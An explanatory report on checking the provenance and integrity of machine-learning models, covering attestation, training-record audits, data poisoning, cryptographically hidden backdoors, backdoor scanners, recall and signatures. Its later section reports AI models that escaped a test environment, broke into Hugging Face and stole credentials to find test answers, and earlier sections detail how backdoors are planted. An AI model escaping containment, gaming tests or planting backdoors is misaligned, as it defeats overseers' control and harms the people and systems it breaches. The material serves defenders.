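Large models train mostly on GPUs, which are harder to attest than CPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that limited support for GPU attestation was an obstacle for Atlas. A later paper by Spoczynski and Melara (2025), *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describes hashing models directly on the GPU. Attesting those results depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends the protected environment to the GPU. The researchers described TDX Connect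 as upcoming.

Atlas also assumes that the hardware has no known flaws, and it leaves physical attacks out of scope. This is a serious limitation if the lab under suspicion owns the machines. Liu and Tsai note that attestation can prove that an approved quantizer processed the stated inputs, but not that the quantizer works correctly.

### Checking a training record

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check how a model was trained without repeating all of the training. The developer gives an auditor the training data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then looks for signs that the data could not have produced those checkpoints.

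The developer first has to give up some freedom. Otherwise it could choose starting weights close to the finished model, or arrange the data to steer training toward weights it already had. Choi and colleagues therefore derive the random seed s from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r).

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins values end to end, and r is a random number that the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example gives a completely different order, so a developer can't secretly substitute another dataset later and keep the same checkpoints.

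The auditor then tests whether the checkpoints fit that order. The test relies on memorization: a model predicts examples it has just seen slightly better than comparable text it has never seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

memorization = average loss on unseen text − loss on d,

where loss measures how poorly the model predicts. For honest training, average memorization of a batch of data peaks at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. A fabricated checkpoint lacks this peak. The auditor can also look for unusually large jumps between checkpoints and retrain suspicious segments. A segment passes if the retrained weights end up close to the reported ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

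The main experiments used GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The tests exposed a record that joined two separate training runs and another that contained artificial checkpoints blended from real ones. They also caught developers who claimed to have used data they had skipped. The memorization test missed undisclosed extra data, because the auditor can't test examples it doesn't know about, but retraining the affected segment revealed it.

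When run on 1% of the data, the new tests take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, not counting any retraining of segments. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments. If only one was altered, an auditor who retrains a segment at random has a 1 in 18 chance of picking it, unless an unusual jump in the weights reveals which one it is.

Choi and colleagues state that the method misses small additions of data and small direct edits to the weights, either of which could insert a backdoor. It also does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the training data does not exist in advance. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after the initial training, so the method could cover only part of a current model's training.

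Later work has concentrated on retraining. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to its checkpoints by publishing a digest of them. A random value generated after the commitment, such as the digest of the next block in a blockchain, determines which segments the auditor will check. The developer therefore can't prepare honest work for only those segments, and it can delete the other checkpoints after each pass through the data.

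Rounding causes the same problem for retraining as for quantization. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can give different results on different hardware, and even on the same hardware if the order of operations changes. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a check on gradients, the values that determine each update to the weights, that tolerates the differences expected between honest runs. According to the paper, cryptographic proofs of the whole computation are still too computationally demanding for routine training of large models.

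*OPEN-1B* (2026) eliminates the differences by fixing the order in which GPUs add numbers, the order of the data and the order of communication between machines. Anyone can replay any step of the training run on a single piece of ordinary hardware and expect an exact match. Replaying a step would therefore expose any undisclosed example used in it, however small the example's effect on the weights.

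This openness requires publishing the training data, the code and every checkpoint, which most commercial developers would refuse to do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that a verifier could rerun random samples of a developer's work on hardware that keeps the data and weights secret, though both sides would have to trust the hardware.

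## What a valid signature does not establish

A publisher can sign its weights, dataset and training record truthfully and still release a model with a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only on inputs its maker chose. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes backdoors from ordinary malware, which is code hidden in a model's files that can run as soon as someone loads the model. A backdoor is a learned response to a phrase called the trigger, and it is stored in the weights, so a malware scanner has no malicious code to find.

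### Poisoned training data

An attacker can plant a backdoor without breaking into the publisher's systems, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can post. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents an attacker would need. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens of text per weight at each size, so the larger models had far more clean data, and they also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish, and trained every combination three times.

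They tested each model by comparing the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

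The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a simple behavior to learn, and today's largest models have far more than 13 billion weights. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The potential harm is greater in coding agents, which can run commands. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can let attackers run code on a user's machine.

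Provenance records don't prevent this kind of attack. A signed Merkle tree over the dataset would include the 250 poisoned documents, and an exact replay of the training run would reproduce the backdoor. With software, a reviewer can read the source code and rebuild the program to confirm that it matches. The closest equivalent for model weights is the training data, but the largest model in the study trained on 260 billion tokens, far more than any team of reviewers could read. Once someone has identified the poisoned documents, signed records can show which models trained on them.

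### Backdoors planted by the trainer

A dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor far better than an outsider can. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly change any application so that the classifier approves it. The researchers proved two results about whether the bank could detect the backdoor.

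The first result applies to any classifier. The trainer adds a step that checks the input for a hidden digital signature, and only someone with the private key can produce an input that passes. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ. This guarantee covers only testing from the outside. An auditor who examined the weights might notice the extra step.

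The second result holds even if the auditor sees the weights and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. No efficient method can then distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The proof covers two types of network, assuming for one that certain lattice problems are hard and for the other that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof applies only to single-layer networks with weights drawn from a known random distribution. Language models have many layers of trained weights, so this result does not show that backdoors in them are undetectable to an auditor with full access.

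Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the idea to deeper networks. The first layer has to be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The trainer obtains a secret vector z for which

M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

for every input x, where M is the model. The trainer can therefore change an input greatly while the output stays almost the same. Honest and backdoored models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would barely help an auditor tell them apart. Language models aren't built this way either.

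The same vector, z, could also prove who trained a model. The trainer reveals z, and anyone can confirm that the model gives nearly the same output for z as for an input of all zeros. Nobody else could feasibly have found such a vector. This check takes two queries and doesn't require the model's files, so it would work when a user can't compute a digest.

The two white-box constructions withstand an auditor with full access. In both, the trainer changes only the random numbers, so a record of the data and code would be accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply those numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly. Choi and colleagues' rule for choosing the random seed would similarly restrict the trainer.

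An outsider who can only poison data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attacks in which the secret rule for recognizing triggers reaches the model only through the labels on poisoned examples. If training on those examples is enough for the model to learn the rule, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn it by running the same training. The defender still has to obtain the examples, and the proof does not show how to detect whether a model has a backdoor.

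### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Washing your hands removes germs whether or not you can see them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this analogy for methods that remove backdoors without detecting them. They illustrate the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program calculate

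(x + u) + (y − u).

This takes three calls to the program, so the result is wrong at most about 45% of the time. Repeating the calculation with many values of u and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The program never receives x and y together, so an attacker gains little by choosing a pair on which it fails.

The method depends on the task having a known mathematical structure. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers are close to linear functions, polynomials or certain simple yes-or-no functions such as shallow decision trees, but they don't cover text generation.

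Further training by the user may not disrupt a backdoor in the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive such training. Further training would also invalidate the publisher's signature.

### What signatures and scans contribute

A valid code signature does not establish that a program is safe, as the signed SolarWinds updates that contained malicious code showed. A signature does make it hard for a publisher to deny releasing a harmful model, and the model's digest identifies affected copies. A testing organization can also sign its results for a particular digest, so that users know the tests covered the files they have.

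Pearcy (2025) argues in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* that a scan looks for malicious code in a model, and a signature then shows that the company is deploying the model that was scanned. Pearcy's employer, HiddenLayer, sells a model scanner.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face that found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. The main campaign hid a Windows trojan in GGUF files. The attacker later changed the chat template, the part of the file that formats each prompt, so that the model would tell users to run a command that unpacked the trojan. Signing would not have stopped this, because the account's owner made the change and could have signed the new version too.

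Backdoors in weights are harder to find. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples that planted the backdoor, so Microsoft's scanner prompts a model to reproduce fragments of those examples, then tests which fragments act as triggers. Microsoft says the scanner worked on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and had a low false-positive rate. Microsoft also says it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and can miss other backdoors.

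*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise that a backdoored model will reveal its trigger when it generates text freely. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor. The test covered a single backdoor and did not use the full scanner.

Other methods examine the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. When the attacker trained the model to evade this method, traces of the trigger remained, but the trigger no longer ranked first overall.

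*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports 97% accuracy and a false positive rate below 2% on 500 adapters, which are small add-ons to a model. One-fifth of those adapters were poisoned. Backdoors are probably much rarer on a public hub, so most alarms there would be false. At a 2% false positive rate, a scan of as many repositories as Düzgün examined could wrongly flag about 65,000.

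Test results from one machine may also not hold on another. *FloatDoor* (Eisenbarth, 2026) demonstrated a backdoor triggered by the hardware instead of the input. It exploits the small rounding differences between processors that also make quantized files hard to reproduce. The same weights behaved normally on most platforms but produced insecure code on the one the attacker had chosen. In *Weight2Shell* (2026), a demonstration by the security company CertiK, identical weights were harmless on an NVIDIA GPU but ran a command on a Mac. Signed test results should therefore state the hardware and software the tester used, and a user with a different setup should repeat the tests.

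### What actually runs

A model's behavior also depends on things outside the signed files. For example, many users change it by adding a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights. If W is the matrix of weights in one layer, the adapter supplies two much smaller matrices, B and A, and the software uses W + BA instead of W. For a layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter might add 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. The base model's files still match their signature, which does not cover B or A.

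The system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the user's messages, is usually outside the signed folder too. A publisher can sign an adapter or a prompt as a separate file, but the user then has to check all the parts and confirm that the software combines them as intended.

Users of a hosted model can check none of this. They send text to a company's server and receive text back, so they have no file to hash. The company could switch to a quantized version or add an adapter without telling them. Hardware attestation could give users some evidence of what the server is running:

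1. The serving software hashes the weights, any adapters and the system prompt when it loads them.
2. The user's device sends the server a random value, which prevents the server from reusing an old statement.
3. The server's chip signs a statement containing the digest of the serving software, the digests from step 1, the random value and a new public key.
4. The user's device checks the chip's signature, compares the model's digests with the publisher's signed manifest, and encrypts the conversation so that only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

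The public key ties the conversation to the attested server. Without it, the operator could get a valid statement from one server and send the user's messages to another. Publishers could take part without releasing their weights, since a digest reveals almost nothing about them. Users could at least tell whether the model had changed since an outside tester examined it. They would still have to trust the chip and rely on someone to review the serving software, because unreviewed software could report false digests.

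### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that uses attestation to protect a model's publisher. Some customers want to run confidential models on their own machines, where the publisher can't prevent copying. Under the standard, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine proves it is running approved software.

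Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how a customer's machine gets the key to encrypted model weights. The machine requests a single-use challenge from a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key. The machine then returns hardware attestation that covers the challenge, the running software and a temporary public key. The broker checks this evidence and encrypts the decryption key so that only that machine can read it. If the software doesn't match the approved version, the broker withholds the key. The manifest can also link to an OMS signature, which connects the encrypted weights to their publisher.

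The public demonstration shows much less than this. It runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary program, with made-up hardware evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 cases in the test suite pass, but they check only the protocol's logic and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers.

Even on real hardware, the broker cannot recognize an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key, because the signatures would be valid. Attestation also won't prevent someone from exporting the weights if the approved software includes a function that does so, as Imran Siddique of OPAQUE acknowledges in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

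### Recalling a model

A publisher that discovers a backdoor after release has no reliable way to withdraw the weights. It can revoke its certificate and delete the files from the hub, but anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep running it. Users who checked the signature only once, after downloading, would not learn of the revocation. Sigstore certificates expire minutes after signing, so there is little to revoke. The publisher would instead have to maintain a signed list of withdrawn digests, and users' software would have to check that list each time it loads a model.

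Much ordinary software avoids this problem by updating itself. A web browser checks its maker's server and installs new versions, so the maker can replace a faulty release on most machines fairly quickly. Downloaded weights usually have no such mechanism. The lack of one also has an advantage, because an attacker who compromises the publisher can't push a harmful update to users the way the SolarWinds attackers did.

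Modified copies are even harder to recall. Quantized, fine-tuned and merged versions have new digests, so a list of withdrawn originals would not include them. Signed attestations could help, because anyone could search for those that list the withdrawn model as an input, but this would find only versions whose makers had recorded their origin.

The Weight Custody Manifest comes closer to a real recall. The customer's machine must regularly renew its permission to run the model, and if the permission lapses, the machine must stop running the model and erase the key. This works only if the customer has never obtained an unencrypted copy, so it can't help with openly released weights. Hosted models are the easiest to recall because the company can replace them for everyone at once on its own servers, but their users are the least able to check what they are getting.

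### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 an intruder broke into Hugging Face. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026), an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers. Over a weekend, the agent collected credentials, moved into several internal systems and gained access to some internal datasets. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had altered any public models or datasets, and verified that the company's published software packages were clean.

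On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were responsible. The company had been testing the models' hacking abilities with some of their usual safeguards turned off. They escaped the test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions, which they obtained from its production database. OpenAI later said it had deactivated the prototype.

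Hugging Face published a fuller account in late July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports about 17,600 actions over four and a half days and mentions a shared credential with administrator rights. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company found no unauthorized changes to the software it had shipped and no sign of writes to its database from the machines it examined. The article cautions that these findings do not show that the intruder was unable to make changes.

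The models were searching for test answers and had no apparent reason to alter anyone's weights. An intruder with similar access but a different goal might have tried. The table shows which changes a signature would have exposed, assuming the publisher signed the model on its own systems and the user knows whose signature to expect and checks it.

| Change made by the intruder | Result of the user's check |
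|---|---|
| Alters a signed file | Fails, because the digest no longer matches |
| Alters the model and signs it with another key | Fails, because the signer is not the expected one |
| Deletes the signature | Fails, if the user refuses unsigned models |
| Replaces the model with an older signed version | Passes, unless the user specifies which version to expect |
| Alters a file that the publisher left out of the manifest | Passes |
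| Poisons a dataset that a developer later uses for training | Passes, because the developer signs the resulting weights |

If the hub signs models for their authors, as in the Kaggle prototype, an intruder who controlled the signing service could also produce valid signatures for altered models. The authors could discover this only by finding unexpected entries in the transparency log. No signature would have revealed that the OpenAI models stole credentials and read private data.

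After the breach, users of signed models could check for themselves that the files still matched what the publisher had released, while users of unsigned models had to rely mainly on Hugging Face's investigation unless they had recorded a model's digest beforehand.
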